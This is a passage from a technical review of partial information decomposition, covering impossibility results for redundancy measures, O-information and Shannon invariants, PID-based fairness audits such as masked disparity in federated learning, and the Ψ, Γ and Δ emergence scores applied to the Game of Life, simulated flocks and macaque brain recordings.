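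Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier had earlier found a contradiction with the same sources and target, but they also assumed the identity property and took their result as evidence that this property causes difficulties. Matthias and colleagues prove that non-negativity and the chain rule already imply the identity property, so dropping it as an assumption does not remove the contradiction. They also replace non-negativity with two weaker conditions that are hard to reject: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

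Any two of the three requirements can be satisfied together. For example, I_min satisfies non-negativity and re-encoding invariance but not the chain rule. The theorem applies only to definitions meant to work for every discrete distribution. A definition for a narrower class of systems might satisfy all three requirements, and it is not known whether a definition that covers only continuous variables can.

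### Two systems with the same atoms

A third group of researchers attributes the contradiction to adding up the atoms. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, accept that the exclusive-or triple has three atoms of 1 bit each. They argue that these atoms are not separate pieces of information because all three come from the same relation among the sources, so adding them counts that relation too often. When the target consists of the three sources themselves, they subtract one of the three linked atoms, which gives the correct total of 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

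The correction does not carry over to other targets. Lyu and colleagues show this with a second system of three separate exclusive-or triples, a, b and c. Within each triple, any two bits determine the third. Each source contains one bit from every triple, and the target consists of the three bits in bold.

| | Triple a | Triple b | Triple c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | **a₁** | b₁ | c₁ |
| Source 2 | a₂ | **b₂** | c₂ |
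| Source 3 | a₃ | b₃ | **c₃** |

Source 1 holds a₁, and sources 2 and 3 together determine it, so a₁ belongs to the atom {1}{23}. In the same way, b₂ belongs to {2}{13} and c₃ to {3}{12}. These are the same three atoms as in the single triple, again with 1 bit in each. But a₁, b₂ and c₃ are independent, so the total here is 3 bits, compared with 2 for the single triple. The 2025 paper concludes that no fixed selection of atoms adds up to the total in every system. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) conclude in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* that no formula of any kind can recover the total from the atoms.

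Their theorem assumes that redundancy does not depend on the order of the sources (symmetry), that it satisfies self-redundancy and monotonicity, and that independent sources have no redundancy about the pair they form (the identity property). It also assumes that decompositions of different subsystems agree. Matthias and colleagues accept symmetry and self-redundancy as part of what redundancy means. They do not require monotonicity, because some definitions with negative atoms violate it, and they argue that the identity property should not be a universal requirement. I_min and MMI both violate the identity property, so the theorem does not apply to them.

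Matthias and colleagues also object to changing the addition. If the redundancy and the unique information of X₁ do not add up to the information X₁ gives, then at least one of them is misnamed. Their argument is the stronger one. As long as atoms must add up to the total, two systems with different totals cannot have the same atoms, and a definition with the identity property would distinguish these two by giving the single triple an atom of −1 bit. The theorem by Lyu and colleagues is mainly a reason to keep ordinary addition.

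In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (April 2026), the same researchers, Lyu, Clark and Raviv, try to do without the disputed axioms. They consider only systems in which every group of sources either determines a given target bit or gives no information about it, and they identify the atoms by labelling each target bit with the smallest groups that determine it. Their new example keeps the three-triple layout but makes c₃ the exclusive-or of a₁ and b₂. Every target bit keeps its label, so the atoms stay the same, but the total information falls from 3 bits to 2. They conclude that the problem lies in the lattice itself, whatever axioms one chooses.

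That conclusion is too strong, because the labelling rule acts as an axiom. The rule puts a₁, b₂ and c₃ into three separate atoms even when any two of them determine the third. MMI does not follow this rule, and it distinguishes the two systems. In both, each source alone gives 1 bit, so MMI assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3}. Any two sources give the whole target, so MMI assigns the remaining 2 bits in the original system, and the remaining 1 bit in the altered one, to {12}{13}{23}. The atoms add up to the correct total in both systems, although MMI again treats distinct bits as shared.

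### What each way out costs

Matthias and colleagues discuss a measure based on "shared exclusions", which keeps re-encoding invariance and the chain rule but allows negative atoms. For example, when both inputs to an exclusive-or gate are 0, the output is 0. If one observer sees the first input and another sees the second, the only thing they both know is that at least one input is 0. That leaves three equally likely input pairs, only one of which gives an output of 0, so the probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The shared knowledge is misleading, so the measure gives a negative redundancy of log₂(2/3) ≈ −0.585 bits.

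This reading is coherent but has odd consequences. By the two-source equations, each input has 0.585 bits of unique information about the output, even though it provides no information about that output on its own. The synergy drops from 1 bit to 0.415 in the one case that nearly everyone had agreed on. An evaluator also could not conclude from an atom near zero that nothing is there, because informative and misleading parts may have cancelled.

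I_min and MMI both lack the identity property. I_min never produces a negative atom, however many sources there are. On the disk array, both measures assign 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}, which is reasonable because any two disks are enough to recover the data. They assign the other bit to {1}{2}{3}, as if all three disks stored the same bit. They make the same mistake on the copy gate.

One option is to give up the chain rule, which I_min and BROJA already lack. An evaluator then has to analyse all the components of a target together. Matthias and colleagues find this acceptable when a definition has a convincing practical interpretation, as BROJA does with its bets. However, giving up the chain rule does not resolve the contradiction in the disk array example, because that proof never uses the rule.

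Matthias and colleagues construct a PID that satisfies non-negativity and the chain rule, but its atoms depend on the order in which the target's components are listed, so it lacks re-encoding invariance. They regard this invariance as the least negotiable requirement, and a measure without it seems of little use to an evaluator.

In the *Multivariate* paper, Lyu and colleagues define some quantities directly, without a lattice. For two sources, they replace X₁ with a stand-in, X₁′, that has the same relation to the target Y but is independent of X₂ once Y is fixed. The unique information of X₁ is then I(X₁′; Y | X₂). With more sources, they treat all the others as one group, which avoids calculating thousands of atoms. They define a separate measure for synergy among the full set.

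Their axioms require redundancy, but not synergy, to be non-negative, and the two-source formula can make synergy negative. In the altered AND gate from the BROJA calculation, the two inputs are always equal, so each input alone gives 0.311 bits about the output, and both together give the same 0.311 bits. The formula gives 0.082 bits of redundancy and 0.230 bits of unique information for each input, which leaves −0.230 bits of synergy. Two agents that always send the same noisy message could produce a result like this.

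### O-information

Another option is to summarise the whole system in one number and leave the atoms alone. *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, a review for neuroscientists by Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025), covers several such numbers. The most popular is O-information, written Ω, which is the difference between two measures of dependence. Total correlation (TC) is the amount by which the entropies of the parts, added up, exceed the entropy of the whole:

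TC = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Dual total correlation (DTC) is the entropy of the whole minus whatever is private to each part, meaning the uncertainty about that part that remains for someone who knows all the others:

DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σᵢ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

O-information is then Ω = TC − DTC. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

In the exclusive-or triple, each bit has an entropy of 1 and the three together have 2, so TC = 3 − 2 = 1. Any two bits determine the third, so each bit has zero entropy given the other two, and DTC = 2 − 0 = 2. The O-information is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. For three copies of one coin flip, TC = 3 − 1 = 2 and DTC = 1 − 0 = 1, so the O-information is +1 bit.

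O-information has no target, so the −1 describes only how the three bits relate to one another. The proof by Rauh and colleagues uses the bits' joint state as the target. Each bit then gives 1 bit of information about the target, and these add up to 3 bits against a total of 2, so redundancy dominates. To learn about a harmful outcome, an evaluator has to include the outcome as one of the variables. With two sources and a target, Ω equals redundancy minus synergy.

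Synergy and redundancy cancel in the O-information, as they do in interaction information. A six-part system made of an exclusive-or triple and three copies of an unrelated coin flip has an O-information of −1 + 1 = 0.

### Shannon invariants

With a target, one can do somewhat better. *Shannon invariants* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) proposes two quantities, built from sums and averages of atoms, that can be calculated from entropies alone. Each therefore has the same value under every redundancy function that is consistent with the totals.

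An atom's degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that are enough to obtain it. For {1}{2} that number is 2, for {1}{23} it is 1, and for {12} it is 0. The average over all atoms, weighted by size, is

r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y).

The formula works because an atom that is available from k single sources appears in k terms of the upper sum.

An atom's degree of vulnerability is the number of sources that one cannot do without. For {123} that number is 3, for {12}{13} it is 1, because only source 1 is in both groups, and for {12}{13}{23} it is 0. The weighted average is

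v̄ = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; Y | all the others) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y).

If no atom is negative, r̄ below 1 proves that some of the information is not available from any single part. A v̄ above 1 proves that some of it depends on at least two particular parts, so no single part provides it either. The two measures can differ on which effect is more visible, so both are worth calculating.

Suppose ten agents all know the same one-bit fact, and each also holds one random bit. The target consists of the fact and the exclusive-or of the ten random bits. Each agent alone gives 1 bit about the target and all ten together give 2, so r̄ = 10/2 = 5, which suggests high redundancy. But the other nine agents can't determine the exclusive-or without each agent's random bit, so v̄ = 10/2 = 5 as well, which shows that there is also synergy that r̄ doesn't detect.

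| Sources and target | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or gate, output as target | 0 | 2 |
| Three copies of the target | 3 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or triple, all three bits as target | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ten agents with a shared fact and a joint secret | 5 | 5 |

Neither r̄ nor v̄ can rule out synergy. Suppose three agents hold shares of a two-bit code, where any two shares reveal the code and one share reveals nothing. All three also hold a separate two-bit message in plain text. If the target is the code and the message together, each agent alone gives 2 of the 4 bits, so r̄ = 6/4 = 1.5. Any two agents already determine the target, so the third adds nothing and v̄ = 0. Neither value indicates synergy, even though half of the information can be recovered only by combining shares from at least two agents.

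The number of entropies to calculate grows only in proportion to the number of parts, but estimating them from data can still be hard. Gutknecht and colleagues applied both measures to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with each neuron limited to eight activation levels. r̄ rose and v̄ fell across three successive layers of five neurons. They avoided the estimation problem by treating the training images as the entire population. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about new inputs can't do this, and a system of just 20 binary parts has over a million joint states.

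### What an evaluator can still assert

Evaluators can draw some useful conclusions without using atoms. Suppose all ten agents together give 0.4 bits more information about a harmful outcome than any nine of them do. This result compares only mutual informations, so it doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined. It also means that an evaluator who tested only groups of nine would have missed the extra information.

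If she is willing to assume that no atom is negative, she can also put limits on S, the amount of information that no single part carries:

I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) ≤ S ≤ I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) − maxᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y).

The lower limit assumes that the parts never overlap, and the upper limit assumes that the best single part already covers everything the others give alone. For the ten agents, the upper limit is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The lower limit is 2 − 10 = −8, which says nothing. The degree of vulnerability supplies a better one. No atom can depend on more than n parts, and every atom that depends on two or more belongs to S, so

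S ≥ (v̄ − 1) × I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) / (n − 1).

For the ten agents this is 4 × 2 / 9 = 0.89 bits. The evaluator can therefore report, without choosing a redundancy function, that between 0.89 and 1 bit is inaccessible to every test of a single agent.

She can also divide the parts into two groups and use BROJA. Rauh and colleagues proved that a part's unique information relative to a group never increases as the group grows. An agent therefore has at least as much unique information relative to a few of the other agents as it has relative to all of them combined. Synergy between groups follows no such rule. With an exclusive-or gate, the synergy between the two inputs is 1 bit, but it drops to zero if the first group also contains a copy of the second input. Researchers who report synergy between two groups of agents therefore have to list the members of each group, and those who report a value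 for any single atom have to name the redundancy function they used.

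## Unfair decisions that cancel out in the average

Suppose a bank has two branches that each receive the same number of loan applications, half of them from women. The first branch approves every woman and rejects every man. The second does the opposite. Across the bank, half of the women and half of the men get a loan, so an evaluator who compares those two rates finds no difference, even though each branch decides entirely by the applicant's sex.

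Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether automated decisions depend on attributes such as sex or race, use PID to measure this kind of harm. They don't have to argue that it is a harm, because it already counts as one under discrimination law.

### The two branches in bits

Let Z be the applicant's sex, S the branch and Ŷ the decision.

| Branch (S) | Sex (Z) | Decision (Ŷ) | Probability |
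|---|---|---|---|
| First | Woman | Approved | 1/4 |
| First | Man | Rejected | 1/4 |
| Second | Woman | Rejected | 1/4 |
| Second | Man | Approved | 1/4 |

The target is Z, the person's sex, and the sources are the decision and the branch. Sex can be the target even though the bank doesn't decide it, because mutual information is the same in both directions. Under a common criterion called statistical parity, a decision is fair if it reveals nothing about the protected attribute.

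Half of the approved applicants are women, and so are half of the rejected ones, so I(Z; Ŷ) = 0. The branch alone also gives no information about the applicant's sex, so I(Z; S) = 0. An observer who knows both the branch and the decision can always tell the applicant's sex, so I(Z; Ŷ, S) = 1 bit. As with the exclusive-or gate, the whole bit is synergy.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning Using Partial Information Decomposition*, give this case a name. In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train one shared model without showing each other their data. Hamman and Dutta call I(Z; Ŷ) the global disparity and I(Z; Ŷ | S) the local disparity, and they divide both using BROJA's unique information:

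Unique disparity = min_Q I_Q(Z; Ŷ | S)

Redundant disparity = I(Z; Ŷ) − unique disparity

Masked disparity = I(Z; Ŷ | S) − unique disparity

Masked disparity is the synergy. It counts towards the local disparity but not the global one, while redundant disparity does the opposite and unique disparity counts towards both. Three examples each contain only one kind:

| Rule | Global | Local | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
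| Both clients have the same share of women and approve only men | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unique |
| One client has 90% women and rejects everyone; the other has 90% men and approves everyone | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | Redundant |
| One client approves only women, the other only men | 0 bits | 1 bit | Masked |

### What the decomposition adds

An evaluator can detect the bank's unfair decisions without PID. The conditional mutual information I(Z; Ŷ | S) is 1 bit, which shows that sex matters within the branches. A list of approval rates by sex for each branch would show the same thing.

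In fact, whenever every branch has the same share of women, the decomposition follows entirely from ordinary mutual information. The branch then says nothing about sex, so there is nothing for it to share with the decision and the redundancy is zero. That leaves

Unique disparity = I(Z; Ŷ)

Masked disparity = I(Z; Ŷ | S) − I(Z; Ŷ).

Every PID definition with non-negative atoms gives these values, but PID only renames two numbers the evaluator already had.

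It can add something when the share of women differs between branches. Hamman and Dutta tested this on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and divided the people between two clients in different ways. About a third of the people in the dataset are women. In one run, women made up 30% of the first client's data, close to their share of the whole dataset, and in another they made up 50%.

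| Women at first client | Local | Global | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0363 | 0.0365 | 0.0332 | 0.0032 | 0.0031 |
| 50% | 0.0368 | 0.0413 | 0.0023 | 0.0390 | 0.0345 |

The conditional mutual information is nearly the same in both runs, but PID classifies most of it as unique in the first and as masked in the second. Using MMI instead of BROJA as the redundancy function would make little difference, changing the masked disparity by at most 0.0063 bits in any of the eight runs of this kind.

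The word "masked" is misleading in the second run, though. The global disparity there is larger than the local one, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall figures would have seen a disparity. A simpler example shows why the label is wrong. Suppose one branch has 90% women, the other is equally large and has 90% men, and both approve 60% of men and 40% of women. The bias has the same size and direction in both branches, and it shows in the overall approval rates. The global disparity is 0.029 bits and the local disparity is 0.011. But the branch predicts an applicant's sex better than the decision does, so under BROJA the decision has no unique information about sex, and all 0.011 bits count as masked.

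Masked disparity above zero therefore doesn't prove that anything has cancelled out. To establish that, an evaluator has to use the approval rates to check which sex each branch favours.

### What happened when clients tried to fix the bias

The decomposition is more useful in practice if it can predict when a local remedy will work. Hamman and Dutta tested one on the Adult data by having each client add a training penalty for treating the men and women in its own data differently. They divided the people among clients in three ways: at random, with most women at one client and most men at the other, and in a pattern designed to produce masking.

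| Division of the data | Local, before → after | Global, before → after | Masked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0359 → 0.0062 | 0.0359 → 0.0062 | 0 → 0 |
| Mostly separated by sex | 0.0014 → 0.0110 | 0.0431 → 0.0626 | 0.0014 → 0.0110 |
| Designed for masking | 0.1761 → 0.0935 | 0.0317 → 0.0418 | 0.1761 → 0.0882 |

When the division was random, all of the disparity was unique and the penalty removed 83% of it. When the sexes were mostly separated, the disparity was mainly redundant and the penalty increased both local and global disparity. Hamman and Dutta say the penalty also made disparities worse in the third case, but in their results the local disparity fell by almost half while the global disparity rose by about a third.

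Hamman and Dutta created the masking in the third case artificially, by giving one client mainly men with high incomes and women with low incomes, and the other client mainly the reverse. As they shuffled people between the clients to weaken this pattern, masked disparity fell from 0.164 bits to 0.006. The experiment confirms that the measure responds to masking, but it doesn't measure how often masking occurs among real branches.

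If this division were perfect, a model that predicted everyone's income correctly would approve only men at one client and only women at the other, even if it ignored both sex and client. These decisions would be unfair at each client by the standard of statistical parity. Someone who thinks lenders may consider income would disagree, but the synergy is the same either way.

### Bias that a job requirement explains

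A version of this problem arises in employment law. A fire department may require applicants to lift a heavy weight, even if more men than women pass, because firefighters have to carry people out of buildings. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) uses PID to separate bias that such a requirement explains from bias that it doesn't.

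The target is again the protected attribute Z. The sources are the hiring decision Ŷ and the required feature, here the result of the lifting test, which they write as X_c. Everything that the decision alone reveals about sex then falls into two parts:

I(Z; Ŷ) = Red(Z: Ŷ, X_c) + Un(Z: Ŷ | X_c).

If the department hires on the lifting test alone, any information the decision gives about sex is redundant, because the test result already gives it, and the lifting requirement explains it. If the department also favours men when it reads letters of reference, the decision can give unique information about sex, which is not in the test result and which the lifting requirement doesn't justify.

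Conditional mutual information seems easier to use, since it compares men and women who have the same test result, but it can make a fair employer look biased. *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability* (Dutta and Hamman, 2023) describes a company that gives applicants for programming jobs a biased coding test. Ability is 0 or 1 with equal probability for both sexes, and the test adds a point for men. The company also reads code samples, which show true ability, and hires everyone whose ability is 1.

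Sex has no influence on who gets the job. But among applicants with a test score of 1, the men all have an ability of 0 and the women all have an ability of 1, so the company hires only the women. Half of all applicants have this score, so the conditional mutual information between sex and the decision, given the score, is 0.5 bits. The unique information is correctly zero, because the decision by itself carries no information about sex. The 0.5 bits are synergy between the decision and the biased test.

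Ignoring synergy avoids a false alarm in this case, but in other cases all of the unfairness appears as synergy. Dutta and colleagues imagine a system that shows an advertisement for expensive housing to white people with high incomes and Black people with low incomes. The advertisement reaches both races equally often, so unique information is zero, even though the system has excluded exactly those Black people who could afford the housing.

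No formula that uses only the observed data can always separate the two situations. The proof is in a longer paper, *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), and it can be retold with an employer who reverses the test result for one sex before hiring:

- In the first version, the test itself was reversed for that sex. The employer's correction restores true ability, and the decision is fair.
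- In the second version, the test was accurate. The employer now hires able applicants of one sex and unable applicants of the other.

Sex, test result and decision have the same joint distribution in both versions, so PID gives the same atoms for both, including 1 bit of synergy. The versions differ in what causes the test result, but the data don't contain that cause. The longer paper measures total disparity as I(Z; Ŷ | U), where U stands for the hidden causes, such as ability, that sex does not influence. This measure is 0 bits in the first version and 1 bit in the second, but an evaluator can calculate it only if she knows how the data were generated.

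### Using the measures in training

Both papers also used these quantities as penalties during training. The shorter one simulated a system that decides who sees an advertisement for an editing job. The protected attribute is whether a person is a native English speaker. The system scores people on their writing samples, their browsing history and how near they live. Writing samples and browsing history both favour native speakers, but only writing is a job requirement.

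With no penalty, the model gave all three features equal weight and matched 98.5% of past decisions. With a strong penalty on I(Z; Ŷ), it relied almost entirely on where people live, which it weighted about 14 times as heavily as writing, and it matched only 70.2%. With an equally strong penalty on I(Z; Ŷ | X_c), it gave browsing history almost no weight, kept a substantial weight on writing and matched 80.8%. Some of the lost accuracy is intended, because the past decisions were biased.

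In the longer paper's further simulations, a penalty on unique information never raised a false alarm but missed masked disparity. A penalty on conditional mutual information caught some masked disparity, but it also detected unjustified bias in simulated data that had almost none, and training with the penalty on that data reduced accuracy considerably.

That paper also trained a network on the Adult data, with weekly working hours as the job requirement. Training for statistical parity reduced I(Z; Ŷ) as intended, but left I(Z; Ŷ | X_c) higher than I(Z; Ŷ). So a model can look fairer overall than it does among people who work the same hours. Nobody knows the true causes behind the census data, so part of that difference could be a false alarm like the one in the coding test.

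Researchers have since extended the approach to other audits. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) takes the decision and the true outcome as the two sources. If together they carry any information about the protected attribute, at least one of three standard fairness criteria must fail. Halder and others published a framework in 2025 that uses PID to examine spurious associations in datasets, according to *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026). *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies PID to unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular data.

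### Why fairness is a favourable case

Many of the usual difficulties with PID do not arise here. There are only two sources, so BROJA can divide the information completely. In the lending example, sex, branch and decision have eight possible combinations, and a bank's ordinary records are enough to estimate the probability of each. The evaluator also knows which harm to look for, because the protected attribute is the target. An evaluator of several agents that might cause harm together rarely has any of these advantages.

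The case also provides little evidence about emergence, because its sources are a decision and a label for where someone made it, not interacting parts of an AI system. The two branches could produce a full bit of synergy even if they had never been in contact.

Even here, small samples can produce masked disparity without any discrimination. Suppose a bank doesn't discriminate and has 1,000 branches with 20 applicants each. Most branches will still approve one sex slightly more often by chance. These differences cancel across the bank but not within branches, so a direct estimate would show roughly 0.036 bits of masked disparity, about as much as the entire disparity in Hamman and Dutta's random division. The evaluator can check for this with a null model by shuffling the applicants' sexes within each branch, recalculating, and seeing how much disparity remains.

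She also has to know which grouping to examine. If she had divided the two-branch bank's customers by age instead of by branch, both the conditional mutual information and the synergy could have been zero. In one of the simulations in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, a feature outside the job requirements masked the disparity, and only a penalty that took that feature into account reduced the disparity. The researchers knew which feature to choose because they had built the simulation.

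## Systems that change over time: from simulated flocks to trained control policies

In the bank example, each loan decision was a separate event. A flock of birds or a running neural network moves from one state to the next, so a decomposition can use the system's future state as its target and the current states of its parts as its sources. An evaluator then doesn't have to choose a harmful outcome in advance, but the result doesn't measure harm.

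Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built a theory of emergence on this idea. They begin with a macro variable V, a quantity computed from the current state of all the parts, such as the centre of a flock. V is causally emergent if it has unique information about the system's future:

Un(Vₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) > 0,

where Xₜ is the state of the parts at time t. The comparison is with each part by itself. Someone who knew the state of every part could compute V and would learn nothing from being told it. V can therefore depend entirely on the parts and still predict something that none of them predicts alone, a combination that philosophers have often considered paradoxical. A stricter version of the definition compares V with every group of up to k parts.

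Rosas and colleagues also proved that a system has a causally emergent macro variable exactly when its parts have synergy about their joint future. An evaluator can in principle measure this synergy without guessing what V might be, but she needs a redundancy function and enough data to estimate how all the parts behave jointly.

### Causal decoupling and downward causation

In a simple system of two bits, a rule redraws both bits at random at each step but keeps their parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. From 01, the next state is 01 or 10 with equal probability, and from 00 it is 00 or 11. Each bit is random at every step, so neither bit alone predicts anything, but the current parity perfectly predicts the next parity. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, in which a macro variable predicts a collective property of the future that no single part shows.

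In downward causation, the macro variable predicts the future of an individual part. Suppose that at each step, the first of two bits becomes the exclusive-or of both current bits, and the second is set by a coin flip. The current parity then determines the first bit's next value, although neither current bit alone predicts it.

PID can't separate these cases when the target is the joint future, because it treats the target as a single variable. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, decompose the future as well as the present. For two parts, their method, ΦID, gives 16 atoms, one for each pairing of a kind of information in the present with a kind in the future. Causal decoupling is the atom Syn → Syn. Downward causation consists of Syn → Un₁, Syn → Un₂ and Syn → Red. These four atoms add up to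 all the synergy that the parts have about their joint future.

Mediano and colleagues compare three systems in which the present gives 1 bit about the future and no part predicts its own next value:

| Rule for the next step | Atom that contains the bit | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The second part copies the first; the first is redrawn | Un₁ → Un₂ | Transfer |
| The first part becomes the exclusive-or of both; the second is redrawn | Syn → Un₁ | Downward causation |
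| Both parts are redrawn with the same parity | Syn → Syn | Causal decoupling |

An older measure, which subtracts the parts' predictions of themselves from the total, gives 1 bit for all three.

Mediano and colleagues found an everyday example of "downward causation" in the breathing and heart rate of 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*. As in earlier studies, breathing helped to predict heart rate more than heart rate helped to predict breathing. Most of that difference came from a downward atom, in which breathing and heart rate jointly predicted the next heart rate.

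ΦID requires more assumptions than PID. Of the 16 values used to calculate the atoms, nine are ordinary mutual informations and six follow from a redundancy function. The last requires an extra rule for information that both parts share now and both share at the next time step. Mediano and colleagues used MMI, then repeated their analyses with a second function. Across 1,053 real and simulated datasets, the two resulting versions of a related measure of integration had a rank correlation of 0.95, so they ordered the systems similarly, though the amounts could differ.

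### What "causal" means here

Every quantity in this theory is calculated from the joint distribution of the system's present and next states. If a researcher obtained that distribution by watching the system, "causal" applies only in Granger's sense, meaning that one thing helps to predict another. If she set the present state and recorded what followed, she can, under some further conditions, interpret the result as an effect of her intervention. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, point out that the two interpretations agree when the researcher has measured every relevant variable.

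Hidden variables can make the results of observation and intervention disagree completely. Suppose a scheduler outside the data sends one bit to each of two agents at every step, and the parity of the two bits stays the same throughout each run. An observer finds that the parity at one step predicts the parity at the next, which looks like perfect causal decoupling. But if she overwrites one agent's bit, as she can with AI agents, the parity at the next step doesn't change, because the scheduler sets the new bits regardless of what the agents hold.

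### A score that needs only pairs of variables

Rosas and colleagues derived a practical test, Ψ, which avoids calculating any atoms. The derivation has two steps.

1. Take the macro variable's next value, Vₜ₊₁, as the target. As with any target, if no atom is negative, the information that no single part carries is at least the total minus the sum of the parts: I(Xₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).
2. The total is hard to estimate because Xₜ contains every part. But Vₜ is computed from Xₜ, so it can't be more informative than Xₜ. Replacing I(Xₜ; Vₜ₊₁) with I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) can only lower the result, which therefore remains a valid lower limit.

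This gives

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

If Ψ is positive, at least that much information about the macro variable's future is unavailable from any single part. Each term in Ψ involves only two variables, so computing it for ten binary parts and a binary macro variable takes only eleven tables of four cells each. The full joint distribution of the parts' current and next states has over a million combinations.

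In the two-bit system that keeps its parity, the parity gives 1 bit about its next value and each part gives none:

Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit.

Two companion scores concern the type of emergence. Γ is the most that V tells about the next state of any one part:

Γ = maxⱼ I(Vₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁).

A positive Ψ with Γ = 0 is enough to establish causal decoupling. The score for downward causation, Δ, subtracts what the individual parts already predict about part j:

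Δ = maxⱼ [I(Vₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁)].

A positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation.

Rosas and colleagues say these tests are valid for any PID with a few basic properties. One is that the synergy about the whole future must be at least as large as the synergy about anything computed from it. MMI has this property, but BROJA doesn't, since its synergy can fall when the target gains information. Under BROJA, a positive Ψ therefore shows synergy about the macro variable's future but not necessarily about the joint future of the parts.

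### Particles, flocks and a monkey's wrist

The first test used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, called particles, hold together and travel across the grid. Rosas and colleagues placed two particles facing each other on a grid of 225 cells, ran the game for 1,000 steps and used the types of particle present as V. The mutual information between the initial and final types was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58. Γ was only 0.009, so knowing the particles gave almost no information about any one cell. Rosas and colleagues suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells.

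The second test simulated ten birds. Each steered towards the group, away from its nearest neighbour, and in the same direction as the birds nearby. V was the centre of the flock. Ψ was positive when avoidance was moderate, which is when the motion looks most like a real flock. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, they circled in formation. The centre was then easy to predict from its own past, but the individual birds' information about its future added up to even more than the centre's own, so Ψ was negative.

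In the third test, the parts were 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque that was reaching for objects. Rosas and colleagues trained a model to estimate wrist position from the electrode signals and used the estimate as V. They couldn't use the actual position because it also depends on brain activity that the electrodes miss, and even a variable unrelated to the parts gets a positive Ψ if it changes slowly. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. As a control, they shuffled the wrist positions in time and repeated the whole analysis, including the training. Ψ was significantly lower, so smooth brain signals and the fitting procedure don't fully explain the original value.

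### A positive score without interaction

Ψ doesn't test whether the parts of a system influence one another, which is what many people would take emergence to mean. If someone flips two coins once and never touches them again, their parity stays the same forever, so it gives 1 bit of information about its own future. Neither coin alone gives any information about the parity, so Ψ = 1. Γ is zero, so the coins also meet the criterion for causal decoupling.

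Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same problem in a system with continuous motion. They derived exact formulas for particles that take random steps along a line, with or without springs between them. Their centre of mass moves as a random walker of its own, whether or not the springs are there. For ten particles without springs, the formulas give the following values between the ninth step and the tenth:

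I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) = 1.66 bits

I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) = 0.068 bits for each particle

Ψ = 1.66 − 10 × 0.068 = 0.98 bits.

The particles never affect one another. The synergy comes from adding up independent quantities, as when counting the heads in two coin flips. Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such a centre of mass "statistically autonomous".

An evaluator can check for this by building a null model that takes each part's history from a different run. Parts from different runs can't have interacted. For the untouched coins, the recombined data still give Ψ = 1, so interaction isn't needed to explain the score. For the bits that are redrawn with the same parity, Ψ drops to 0. Shuffling the time steps within each run wouldn't distinguish the two systems. Parity is constant throughout a run in both, so Ψ would stay at 1.

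### A negative score with synergy

Suppose three parts each hold two bits. The first bits are redrawn at every step with their parity conserved, as before. The second bit is the same for all three parts and never changes. Let V consist of the parity of the first bits and the shared second bit.

V predicts both of its components perfectly, so I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) = 2 bits. Each part knows the common bit but learns nothing about the parity from its own first bit, so it gives 1 bit. The result is

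Ψ = 2 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −1 bit.

Yet the parity is still available only from all three parts together, so 1 bit is synergistic. Ψ is negative because the formula subtracts the common bit three times, although V contains it only once. The lower limit for the ten agents with a shared fact and a joint secret was negative for the same reason. A negative Ψ is therefore inconclusive, as Rosas and colleagues say.

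Ψ depends as much on the choice of macro variable as on the system. With the parity alone as V, the same three parts give Ψ = 1. In *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues address this by training a model to find suitable macro variables. An evaluator who does this should calculate the final score on new data, because a search over many candidates can find a high score by chance.

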